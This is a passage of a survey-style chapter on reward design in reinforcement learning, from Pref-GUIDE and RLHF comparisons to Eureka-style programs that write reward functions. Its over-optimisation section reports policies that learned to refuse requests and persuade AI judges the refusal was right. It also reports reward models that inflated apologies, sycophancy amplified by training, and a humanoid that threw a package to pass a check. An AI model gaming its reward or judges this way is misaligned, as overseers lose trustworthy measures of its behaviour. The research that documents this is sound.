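The researchers formed this group from test scores, which makes the comparison fairer than picking trainers by how well their agents did, as Knox and Stone had done in Mountain Car. The size of the relationship is unclear because the correlation coefficient the paper reports is outside the possible range. Six tests and three tasks also allow 18 correlations, some of which could look significant by chance.

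### Pref-GUIDE: ratings turned into comparisons

GUIDE imitates the trainer on the assumption that the same behaviour always deserves the same rating. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, found that trainers often rated the same behaviour differently. They used an image-recognition network to find short clips from the same session that looked alike but were at least 100 steps apart, and many pairs had very different ratings. The inconsistency was clear in the two mazes and weaker in Bowling.

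Ji and Chen attribute the inconsistent ratings to changing standards, since trainers may reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the target. This explanation agrees with the virtual dog experiment, but inconsistent ratings alone don't prove that standards rose. Similar clips would also get different ratings if a trainer stopped paying attention, moved the mouse unusually late, or remembered what the agent had done before the clip began.

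Pref-GUIDE compares only ratings given close together in the session. It takes ten ratings in a row, covering five seconds, and compares every pair of clips among them, which gives 45 comparisons. The clip with the higher rating wins, unless the ratings differ by less than 5% of the full range, in which case the pair counts as a tie. For example, ratings of 0.62 and 0.58 would tie. The ten-rating window then moves forward by one rating. Ten minutes of feedback give more than 10,000 different pairs. The program uses them to fit a reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, a standard way of turning comparisons into scores.

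A second version pools the trainers' opinions. The program fits a separate reward model to each of the 50 people's comparisons, then uses all 50 models to label each pair of clips. It averages these labels to get a new label for the pair, which is close to 1 or 0 if the models agree and near 0.5 if they are split. It then fits the final reward model to the new labels.

Ji and Chen recruited no new trainers. They took the recorded ratings from GUIDE, loaded the agents as they were when the trainers left, and changed only the source of the ratings after that point. The agents then trained for another 15 minutes in Bowling and 50 minutes in each maze. (Ji and Chen give the length of human training in Bowling as 5 minutes, while the earlier paper gives 10.)

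With the 15 trainers who had scored highest on the tests, reward models fitted to a single person's comparisons beat GUIDE's imitation in all three tasks. With all 50 trainers included, the reward models did slightly worse than GUIDE's imitation in Find Treasure. Comparisons therefore help when the ratings are good but don't make up for careless ones. Removing either the five-second window or the rule for ties made the agents worse.

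The pooled version did better than GUIDE and the single-trainer models in every task, with the top 15 and with all 50. It also beat the expert's dense reward in both mazes, but Bowling had no such reward for comparison.

Pooling probably worked because people make different errors, which tend to cancel out. It did not work by outvoting the weaker trainers, since the 15 people with the lowest test scores made up 30% of the group and contributed 29% to 30% of the winning votes. Combining everyone's comparisons in one dataset without voting did better in Bowling but not in the mazes, where Ji and Chen think conflicting labels for similar clips interfered with the model's training.

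The win over the expert's reward shows that the formula was not an upper bound, but it doesn't show that one person's feedback can beat an engineer's formula. Each agent's reward in the second phase drew on 50 people's feedback, and the agents had already had a live trainer in the first phase. They were also compared with only one formula, which combined exploration with distance. Distance can mislead an agent in a maze, as the dead end in the five-by-five example showed, and another engineer might have written a better formula. The result also comes from the same laboratory and recordings as GUIDE, so it does not replicate the original finding with new people.

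### Brain signals and stated reasons

Some newer systems combine coded reward with feedback that people don't have to give deliberately. When a person sees a machine make a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a brain response called an error-related potential (an electrical potential, unrelated to the potentials used in shaping). *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) uses a decoder to estimate from this signal how likely an observer would be to see the agent's action as wrong. It then turns the estimate into a reward and adds it to the sparse coded reward of a robot manipulation task.

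The average success rate was 22% with the coded reward alone. It rose to 37% when the brain signal had a weight of 0.3, but fell to 14% at a weight of 0.5. The spreads were between 32 and 45 points, larger than the averages, so the differences between weights may be partly noise. If the drop at 0.5 is real, it reflects the same difficulty Knox and Stone had, that the benefit of adding feedback to the reward depends on finding the right weight.

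*Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control (2026)* trains a model to predict the brain's response from images of a driving scene and uses the prediction as part of the reward for a simulated car. This removes the need for live recordings, so the model, like GUIDE's imitation of the trainer, can keep giving feedback after the person has left.

*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a reward from people's preferences and their reasons for them, then adds it to the coded reward with a fixed weight. In the Mountain Car experiments, feedback was meant to help the agent maximise the coded reward sooner. In this paper, the coded reward leaves out some of what people want, so the added reward is meant to change which policy is best, and a guarantee that it never does so would defeat the purpose. The experiments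 measure safety as well as success at the task.

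## Reward functions learned from comparisons

People commonly compare recordings of an agent's behaviour, and a reward model fitted to their choices then trains the agent. Pref-GUIDE instead extracted comparisons from ratings that people had given live.

### From choices to scores

A clip's score is the sum of the numbers that the reward model gives to its steps. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, converts the scores of two clips, R₁ and R₂, into the probability that a person will prefer the first:

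P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

Scores of 2 and 1 give 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. Equal scores give 0.5.

To fit the model, the program computes a penalty for each answer, equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. With scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose the first clip and 1.31 if they chose the second. The program reduces the penalty by raising the chosen clip's score and lowering the other's, and it makes a larger correction when the model gave the choice a lower probability. The person doesn't have to say which step made a clip better. If clips in which a robot falls over keep losing, the model fits the answers best by giving falls a low score.

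The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, so comparisons can't show where zero should be. For an agent that sums its rewards, adding a positive constant to the reward at every step could bring back the praise trap.

### Human comparisons against the coded reward

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces learning from preferences to two groups that proposed it independently in 2011. The best-known test is in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. They set the average reward to zero and removed early endings from the tasks, because an ending can reveal what the task is. This also left the agent no reason to put off finishing.

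"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained agents in three ways: on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons of clips, on a reward model fitted to synthetic comparisons by a program that always chose the clip with the higher coded reward, and on the coded reward itself. All the agents were scored by the coded reward. Most of the people were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They compared clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds over each pair, while the agent kept training on the latest version of the reward model. The system fitted three reward models and selected the pairs of clips for which their predictions differed most.

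On all eight robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons performed nearly as well as agents trained with the coded reward. Human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones, and at worst about half as efficient. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than with the coded reward, even though the synthetic answers came entirely from that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which makes the signal easier to learn from.

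On the Ant task, a four-legged robot did significantly better with human comparisons than with synthetic ones. The researchers had told people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The coded reward also had a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less. Part of the credit therefore belongs to whoever wrote the instructions, who passed on design knowledge much as an engineer does by writing a reward term.

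The Atari games needed more labels and gave more mixed results. People made 5,500 comparisons per game, which typically worked as well as the same number of synthetic ones or slightly worse. In Space Invaders and Breakout, even agents trained on synthetic comparisons never matched those trained on the coded reward, although they improved a lot. In Qbert, agents trained on human comparisons never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, agents trained on human comparisons beat those trained on the coded reward. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely receives the coded reward for doing so, but people favoured any progress towards overtaking.

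The human results come from a single run per task, while the results for the other methods are averages of five runs on the robot tasks and three on the games. One of the researchers supplied the feedback for two of the robot tasks. The broad pattern is believable, but small differences in performance between human and synthetic labels could be due to chance.

The comparison also leaves out the tasks for which the method is most useful, because scoring the results required a coded reward function. In a separate demonstration, the researchers used 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. They could not see how to write a reward function for backflips.

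### How this differs from a live trainer

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Kaufmann and colleagues survey, the person need not always be present and the agent never waits for an answer. Christiano and colleagues' contractors judged less than 1% of what the agents did, and the reward model scored the rest. GUIDE's model of its trainer learned from only ten minutes of one person's feedback, whereas comparisons can come from many people over weeks. Researchers can also reuse comparisons to train other agents.

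An agent with a reward model also differs from TAMER in that it adds up predicted reward over future steps. Its judges can therefore reward what looks good in a clip and leave the agent to work out how to achieve it.

People who judge recordings still need to make new judgements as training proceeds. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, some agents in the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless rallies, because the early clips covered too little of the game for the reward model. Each comparison also carries little information. In *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) call comparisons a very limited form of feedback next to the demonstrations, corrections and comments that people use when they teach each other. However, Christiano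 and colleagues found it much easier for people to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

### Language models: human and AI raters

Language models are the largest application of rewards derived from human judgement. The prompt is the state, and the whole response usually counts as one action. Raters compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from these comparisons to score individual responses. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses, often with a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how much the model's probability distribution over responses differs from the starting model's.

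Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers soon asked whether a language model could replace them. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained one set of models on human comparisons and another on comparisons made by Google's PaLM 2, then had people judge both sets' outputs.

| Human evaluators' verdict | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
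| Helpful reply preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Reply judged harmless (starting model: 64%) | 76% | 88% |

When evaluators compared outputs from a model trained on AI labels with those from a model trained on human labels, they chose the first model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time, so there was no clear difference. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels. Training on both kinds of label did no better than training on human labels alone.

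Later evidence favours giving people a larger role in deciding which comparisons to trust. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs of responses and trained eight reward models on the 26 million that passed their checks. In a smaller experiment, they added new pairs to an existing reward model's training data and measured how often the model then picked the better response on standard tests. The average score rose by 0.1 points when language models alone had filtered the new pairs and by 2.3 points when people had. Showing the language models similar pairs that people had already labelled raised the score by 0.9 points over AI filtering alone.

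In that project, people who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the reward model by 0.4 points, while those who could also use search engines, language models and written guidelines improved it by 3.2 points. The study is therefore better evidence for careful checking than for unaided human judgement.

A better test score also does not guarantee a better trained model. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which presents a system for generating preference data, reports that one of the Skywork reward models beat a large general-purpose language model on a standard test. But models trained on data labeled with the Skywork model's scores were significantly worse, so the system uses the general-purpose model instead.

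AI and human raters often agree on which of two models is better but differ on how often it wins. In a small test in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four AI judges favoured a trained model over its starting version on 63.3% of prompts and favoured the starting version on 13.3%. The majority of human raters favoured the trained model on 50.7% and the starting version on 8.7%, and called many more ties. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as consistent but biased. Collecting more labels averages out noise but does not correct an AI judge's consistent preference for the wrong thing.

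### Rewards from checking answers

For some tasks, a program can replace human ratings during training. It compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs the tests for a piece of code, and returns 1 or 0. This is a coded reward like the one for the maze, and it has all the advantages of a reward that registers success exactly. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) credits such rewards with much of the recent progress in mathematics, code and reasoning.

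When answers can take many forms, a language model can check them if it is given the correct answer. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) compared a cheap judge with a stronger one on 1,176 such checks, and they agreed on 97.62% of them. In the 28 disagreements, the cheap judge was wrong 15 times and the stronger one 13 times. Matching an answer to a reference is evidently much easier for AI than deciding which of two essays is better.

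A checkable reward covers only what the program checks. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) gives the example of code repair. A model trained only to pass the tests may rewrite far more of the code than a person would, while one trained to imitate human repairs makes small edits that often don't work. The paper's method rewards both passing the tests and resembling a human repair.

Each source of reward therefore now has its own main use. Checked answers are used for mathematics, programming and other tasks with a definite result. For other tasks, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes human or AI feedback as still the predominant method. AI raters supply most of the feedback where quality is a matter of judgement but people can describe it well enough for a model to apply the description. They can also judge video, as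 vision-language models do for racing agents. Researchers still collect human judgements where the standard itself comes from people. For example, *PrivacyAlign* (2026) uses human annotations to teach AI agents what information is appropriate to share, either by showing the annotations to an AI judge or by training a reward model on them.

Many projects combine learned rewards with coded checks. *Aligning Autoresearch* uses a learned reward to recognise expert writing, and adds coded checks on features such as sentence length and semicolon use, which had drifted from human habits during training.

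### When training exploits the reward model

A reward model is an approximation, and training searches for behaviour that the model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that a model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still be badly wrong about some behaviour. If the model scores that behaviour too highly, training makes it more common. The predicted reward keeps rising while the true quality stalls or falls, a failure known as over-optimisation.

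*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that overrated responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more apologies until training collapsed.

The same thing can happen in a product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins often in their metaphors. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score responses with creature words above other responses to the same problem. Responses with the personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses without the personality, partly because later models trained on earlier models' output. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the training data.

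Stronger judges do not reliably solve the problem. Liu, Yu and colleagues used a large language model as the true standard, trained smaller judges on its verdicts, and then trained policies on the smaller judges' scores. When the smaller judges gave a score directly, most policies eventually reached the maximum of 9 out of 9, while the large model's ratings of them fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it.

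Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do better, because the large model also gave high scores to the policies trained with them. When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policies had learned to refuse requests and add text that convinced the judges the refusal was correct. One small model trained this way scored about 90% on a popular creative-writing test, which uses a different AI judge. Researchers who rely on AI evaluators could therefore mistake over-optimisation for success.

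Collecting new comparisons as the policy changes helps, as it did in Pong. But each round of retraining on fresh human feedback brings a smaller gain, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### The wrong drawer

These cases make it hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the reward and how much from the training method or the task. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) changed only the reward. Luo and colleagues had a robot arm try to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and counted how often it opened the upper drawer and failed the task. The learned reward came from Robometer, which Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained on more than a million recordings of robots and people. They used comparisons that a program assembled without extra human labelling, along with labels for progress and success. The control was the simulator's own measure of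 how far the task was complete.

| Reward used in training | Simulation: success | Simulation: wrong drawer | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 17.2% | 14.1% | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 27.4% | 25.0% | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measure | 31.1% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, corrected images | 31.3% | 16.0% | 18.3% | 10.8% |

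In simulation, training with Robometer's reward raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the rate of wrong-drawer failures by 10.9 points. Training with the simulator's measure raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.6. Each figure is the average of five training runs, and a difference this large in wrong-drawer failures would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.008). The pattern was the same when the policies were tested on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials per reward.

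Training appeared to be going well when judged by the success rate alone. But Robometer could barely tell successes from wrong-drawer failures, giving the success the higher score in only 54% of pairs, where chance is 50%. When successes were paired at random with any failure from the starting policy's runs, the figure was 85%. It was higher because most failures were attempts in which little happened, and those are easy to recognise.

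Training with a KL penalty can explain why successes and wrong-drawer failures both became more common. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each run by exp(r/β), where r is the run's reward and β is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Robometer's average score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 over all runs, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. If every run had its group's average score and β were 0.5, successes would rise from 17% to 30% and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%, while other failures would fall from 69% to 47%. Wrong-drawer failures can therefore become more common even if they score lower than successes, as long as they score higher than the runs they replace.

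*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) applies the same condition to language models that learn to agree with their users. Luo and colleagues used the condition to predict which of three arrangements would go wrong in a second task, where the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. Training with Robometer raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in the arrangement they had predicted and eliminated them in the other two.

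They fixed this by removing the credit for moving the wrong object. After each run, a program copied the simulator's final state, returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its starting position, and redrew the images. Robometer then scored the corrected images. A run that opened only the upper drawer now looked like one in which nothing had happened. As the last row of the table shows, wrong-drawer failures stayed near their starting level, and success rose about as much as it did with the simulator's own measure. Redrawing the images without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset.

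This remedy needs a simulator that can put objects back, although the resulting policy can run on a real robot. The experiment also doesn't show that comparisons caused the problem, because Luo and colleagues used Robometer's estimate of success, which it learns from separate labels. They suspect that Robometer's training data contained too few examples of the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

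Nobody can reset a paragraph in this way, so remedies for language models usually subtract a known bias from the reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty on length, since reward models often favour long answers. The answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and made more mistakes on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, its confidence and accuracy did not change. The penalty had shifted training from length to confidence, which the reward model also overrated. Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on removing such biases and found that none reported enough about the trained model's other habits to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

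## Reward functions written by search programs and language models

A program can look for a reward function in roughly the way an engineer does. It picks a candidate, trains an agent on it, scores the finished agent and uses the score to decide what to try next. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, call the version in which the candidates are pieces of code the reward generation problem. The designer supplies a description of the task and a fitness measure F, which gives a score to any trained policy. If A(r) is the policy that a learning algorithm produces from the reward function r, the program has to find

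r_best = argmax F(A(r)),

which means the r with the highest F(A(r)) among all the functions it can write.

The search therefore has two loops. The inner loop trains each agent using only r, and the outer loop compares the trained agents using only F. In the five-by-five maze, F could be 1 for an agent that reaches the exit and 0 for any other. The search might train one agent on the exit reward, a second on minus the distance to the exit, and a third on the exit reward plus the distance potential. If the second agent ended up pushing against the wall in the dead end, its reward function would score 0 and the program would drop it.

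### Adjusting the numbers in a formula

Singh, Lewis and Barto set out the general problem around 2009. They searched by brute force, training agents on many reward functions and comparing the agents' fitness. The Hungry Thirsty task, which Booth and colleagues later used, comes from this work. Brute force is feasible for the task's four reward numbers, but eight weights with ten possible values each would give 100 million candidates.

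Sorg, Singh and Lewis replaced brute force with small improvements to the reward's parameters θ:

θ ← θ + α × (∂F/∂π) × (∂π/∂θ)

The step size is α. The last factor is how much the policy π changes when a reward parameter changes slightly, and the factor before it is how much that policy change affects true performance. The method suited agents that plan ahead, and in 2018 Zheng, Oh and Singh extended the idea to policies represented by neural networks.

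Other researchers used evolutionary algorithms, which keep the best candidates and vary them at random. Ma and colleagues describe these searches as limited to parameters in templates that people had written for each task. That description is slightly too narrow, because Niekum, Barto and Spector used genetic programming in 2010 to assemble small reward programs from supplied parts. But in all this work, a person had to choose the parts. If nobody included a term for the distance between a robot's fingers and the object, a search over weights would not add it.

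### How Eureka works

Eureka uses a language model to write the whole function. One search goes as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's source code that computes the agent's observations, without any existing reward. Eureka sends it to GPT-4 with a description of the task, such as making a four-legged "ant" run forward as fast as possible.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently. Each must return the value of every term separately, as well as the total.
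3. Eureka trains one agent on each function that runs without errors and scores the agent by F. In every task, at least one of the first 16 functions ran.
4. For the function with the best score, Eureka lists the value of each term and of F at intervals during training. It adds general advice, for example that the agent is unable to improve a term whose value hardly changes, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it.
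5. GPT-4 writes 16 revised functions, and Eureka returns to the third step. It stops after five rounds.

In one example, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target position. GPT-4's first function added the distance between the fingers and the object to the reward, which rewarded the hand for moving its fingers away. The revised version used exp(−10 × distance), which is largest when the fingers touch the object. It also raised the constant in the rotation term from 20 to 30, added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, and gave the three terms weights of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2. A search over weights could have made some of these changes but couldn't have added the penalty.

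Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each training up to 80 agents, and kept the best reward function from as many as 400 candidates. They then trained five new agents on it, which removes much of the luck in the selection. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

### Eureka's results

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, and compared its reward functions with the ones that came with the tasks. Nine of the tasks came with the IsaacGym simulator, and the other 20 came from a benchmark in which two robot hands do things like pass objects and open bottles.

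According to the paper's summary, Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks, or 24 of 29. In the detailed results, Eureka did at least as well as the human reward on 24 tasks: all nine from IsaacGym and 15 of the 20 two-handed ones. The 83% therefore appears to include ties.

The average gain was 52% on a scale where an agent trained directly on F scores 0 and an agent trained on the human reward scores 1. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging because a few tasks had extreme scores.

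When Eureka gave GPT-4 only F, without the values of the separate terms, the average score on the IsaacGym tasks fell by 28.6%. The drop was larger for robots with more joints and sensors. GPT-4 still received each function's overall result in this test, so the drop measures how much the information about why a function did well or badly had helped. Two rounds of 16 functions, with the second round revised using feedback from the first, also gave better results than 32 functions written without feedback.

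An earlier system, L2R, also used a language model but limited it to filling in a template and calling ready-made reward terms. Ma and colleagues built many of those terms from the human-written rewards, which should have helped L2R. It matched Eureka on simple tasks such as balancing a pole, but did much worse on tasks with robot hands.

Ma and colleagues think it unlikely that GPT-4 reproduced human rewards from its training data, because both benchmarks appeared around or after September 2021, when that data ended. Eureka's rewards also correlated only weakly with the human ones, and a few of the better ones correlated negatively. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by inventing two tasks for the ant. With a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, Eureka's rewards taught the ant to lie on its back with a 64% success rate, and to run to a checkpoint and return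 with a 52% success rate. Training directly on the success signal gave 12% and 5%. Neither task had a human-written reward, so the test shows that Eureka can handle new tasks but not that it can beat an engineer on them.

### Who wrote the human rewards?

The researchers who designed the benchmarks wrote the human rewards. Ma and colleagues treat these rewards as expert work but don't report how many hours or revisions went into them. A benchmark gives researchers a common task for comparing learning algorithms, so its reward has to be one that agents can learn from reasonably well, but need not be the best its author could have written.

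Some of the benchmark rewards were clearly poor. Gao and colleagues trained agents on the one for an IsaacGym task in which a robot arm must open a cabinet, and the agents succeeded 11% of the time. An engineer who needed the robot to do this task would have kept improving the reward.

The comparison gave each side an advantage. The benchmark's developers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings to suit the human rewards, and Ma and colleagues left those settings unchanged. Eureka, however, could try hundreds of functions and select the one with the highest F, while the human rewards stayed fixed. A fairer test would give an engineer the same fitness measure, training reports and number of training runs (80 or 400).

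Gao and colleagues provide evidence that how well automatic rewards compare with human ones depends on how good the human reward is. They divided ten two-handed tasks into those where the human reward worked well and those where it worked badly. In the first group, Eureka with GPT-4o-mini reached less than half the human reward's success rate on three tasks: placing an object in a bucket, opening a bottle and stacking blocks. In the second group, all the language-model methods did well. Some of this difference comes from the grouping itself, since any rival method looks better on tasks chosen for a low human score. But Eureka's failures in the first group show that it could not reliably match a good hand-written reward, at least with a small language model.

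### The fitness measure is also hand-written

Eureka can improve a reward function only if somebody has already defined a measure of good performance, F. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, call this its key limitation. If F is as hard to write as the reward, automation only moves the work from writing the reward to writing F.

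F is often much easier to write. For the cabinet, it checks whether the door has opened past 0.39. For the robot hand, it counts how many times in a row the object comes within 0.1 of its target orientation. The objection is weak for tasks like these because the outer loop only needs F to rank agents after training, even though F is too sparse for an agent to learn from easily.

The argument is stronger when success depends on how the agent behaves along the way. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which a simulated humanoid was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it gently to a target. The benchmark's success signal checked only where the package ended up, and Eureka found a reward that taught the humanoid to throw it, which counted as a success. Adding gentleness, posture and contact to the fitness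 measure F would bring back the weighted sum that makes rewards hard to write. Anyone writing a fitness measure for driving would face the same problem.

#### Judging the behaviour on video

Lee and colleagues replaced the numerical measure with a model that evaluates video. Their system uses GPT-5 to divide the instruction into subtasks, write reward functions, and score each recorded run from 0 to 1 on every subtask, with a reason. It keeps the reward function with the highest average score and uses the reasons to guide the next revision. A search takes five rounds, with four candidates per round for tabletop tasks and eight for humanoids.

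On 12 table-top tasks, the system reached a success rate of 0.90 and a score of 0.95 for following the instruction. Eureka also did well, and both beat the benchmark's own dense rewards, which Lee and colleagues reused unchanged. On four humanoid tasks, the new system had a similar success rate to Eureka but followed the instructions better. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, scored how well the instructions were followed, and it may miss some of the same problems as GPT-5. Lee and colleagues wrote the humanoid instructions themselves because the benchmark had none, so a person still had to say what counted as good behaviour, though a sentence was enough.

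#### Deriving the measure from the task text

Cardenoso and Caarls' system, LEARN-Opt, writes its own numerical measure from a description of the robot and the task. A language model first reasons about what good behaviour would look like and proposes how to measure it. It then writes one program to compute the measurement from recorded runs and another to rank the candidate reward functions. LEARN-Opt does this three times and chooses the best reward function by a vote among the resulting programs.

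Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1-nano for both. Only Eureka received hand-written measures. They ran each system ten times per task, with five rounds of eight candidates, and tested the final reward functions with random seeds that the search hadn't used. The baseline was the simulator's default reward, again reused without changes.

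| Task and measure | Default reward | Eureka: average run | Eureka: best run | LEARN-Opt: average run | LEARN-Opt: best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole (angle error × 1,000, lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.02 | 4.52 | 5.59 | 3.40 |
| Hover a quadcopter (distance from target, lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Run as an ant (speed) | 7.04 | 5.55 | 7.82 | 5.30 | 8.07 |
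| Run as a humanoid (speed) | 5.79 | 3.99 | 5.90 | 4.46 | 5.42 |
| Open a cabinet (share of time open) | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.52 |

The average run of each system did worse than the default reward on all five tasks. Only the best of ten runs was competitive with it, and Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that users need to run such a search several times. This also affects how to read Eureka's original results, which came from the best of five searches. However, the model used here was much smaller, so the averages probably understate what a stronger model would achieve.

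The best-run columns also depend on the kind of hand-written measure that LEARN-Opt was meant to do without, because Cardenoso and Caarls used their own measures to pick the best of the ten runs. Someone without such a measure would have to rely on LEARN-Opt's voting programs, and might pick a different run. When they gave LEARN-Opt the hand-written measures during the search, the ant's average speed rose from 5.30 to 7.01 and the quadcopter's average distance fell from 0.75 to 0.46. The average changed little for the humanoid and the cabinet, and got worse for the pole. LEARN-Opt can therefore derive a measure from text, but on some tasks it performs considerably worse than with a hand-written one.

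The text may also be wrong. In the two-handed benchmark, the official description of the DoorCloseInward task says to open a closed door, and the description of DoorOpenInward says to close an open one. A program that derived F from these sentences could reward the opposite of what the designers intended. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (Heng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses structured prompts to reconcile the user's description with an expert's success criteria. This would help with mismatched descriptions, but only if an expert has already written the criteria. *REvolve* (Hazra and Sygkounas, 2025) instead uses people's choices between agents as the fitness measure.

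### Searches with a better memory

Most later systems keep the hand-written F and try to search more efficiently. When Eureka asks for a revision, it shows the language model only the best function from the latest round. If that round went badly, the model has to build on a poor function even if an earlier one was much better. Eureka still returns the best function from the whole search, but the later rounds may not improve on it.

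**RF-Agent**, by Gao and colleagues, stores every reward function in a tree, with each revision attached to the function it came from. It chooses where to continue based on how well a function and its descendants have done, how rarely it has tried that branch, and the language model's estimate of how closely the reward matches an expert's way of doing the task. It then asks the model for several kinds of revision: changing the terms, changing only the weights, combining good functions, studying the sequence of revisions that led to the current function, or writing something deliberately different.

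Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent on 17 tasks, training agents on 80 candidate reward functions for each IsaacGym task and 512 for each two-handed task. On four RTX 3090 graphics processors, a search took about 9 hours for an IsaacGym task and about 40 hours for a two-handed one. On the three two-handed tasks where Eureka had reached less than half the human success rate, RF-Agent matched or slightly exceeded the human rate.

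In *R²E*, Chang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a method of the same name on 14 tasks. The method keeps the five best reward functions found so far and divides each round's 16 requests among three prompts: one for new ideas, one for cautious repairs to the best function, and one for combining two good functions. The first prompt gets more of the requests in early rounds, and the other two get more in later rounds. R²E had the highest average success rate on all eight two-handed tasks.

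**MLREF** (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) stores individual reward terms instead of whole functions. It builds each reward as a weighted sum of terms and sets the weights partly from the language model's judgement and partly from how closely each term's value tracked performance in earlier training. If a round produces nothing close to the best score so far, MLREF returns to the previous collection of terms. Liu and colleagues ran three searches per task and kept the best, training 81 candidates in total, compared with 80 each for Eureka and RF-Agent.

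Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *R*, choose a reward function's terms separately from its numerical parameters. Their method evolves the function's structure, while a language model writes several programs that compare stretches of behaviour. When enough of these programs rank two stretches the same way, the method uses that ranking to tune the parameters, much as a reward model learns from human choices. They report better results than Eureka-style baselines and human-designed rewards on robot control tasks.

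### One cabinet and the averages

On the IsaacGym tasks, the reported averages suggest steady progress, with each new system scoring well above Eureka and the human rewards. The scores use Ma and colleagues' scale, on which the human reward is 1, but without their upper limit of 3. The last column leaves out the cabinet task and is calculated from the published scores for the other tasks.

| Experiment | Method | Average score | Average without the cabinet |
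|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 7 tasks, GPT-4o | Eureka | 2.00 | 1.19 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.68 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues, 6 tasks, Qwen3-Max | Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| | R²E | 2.49 | 1.36 |
| Liu and colleagues, 7 tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Eureka | 2.14 | 1.64 |
| | RF-Agent | 2.63 | 1.49 |
| | MLREF | 3.29 | 1.56 |

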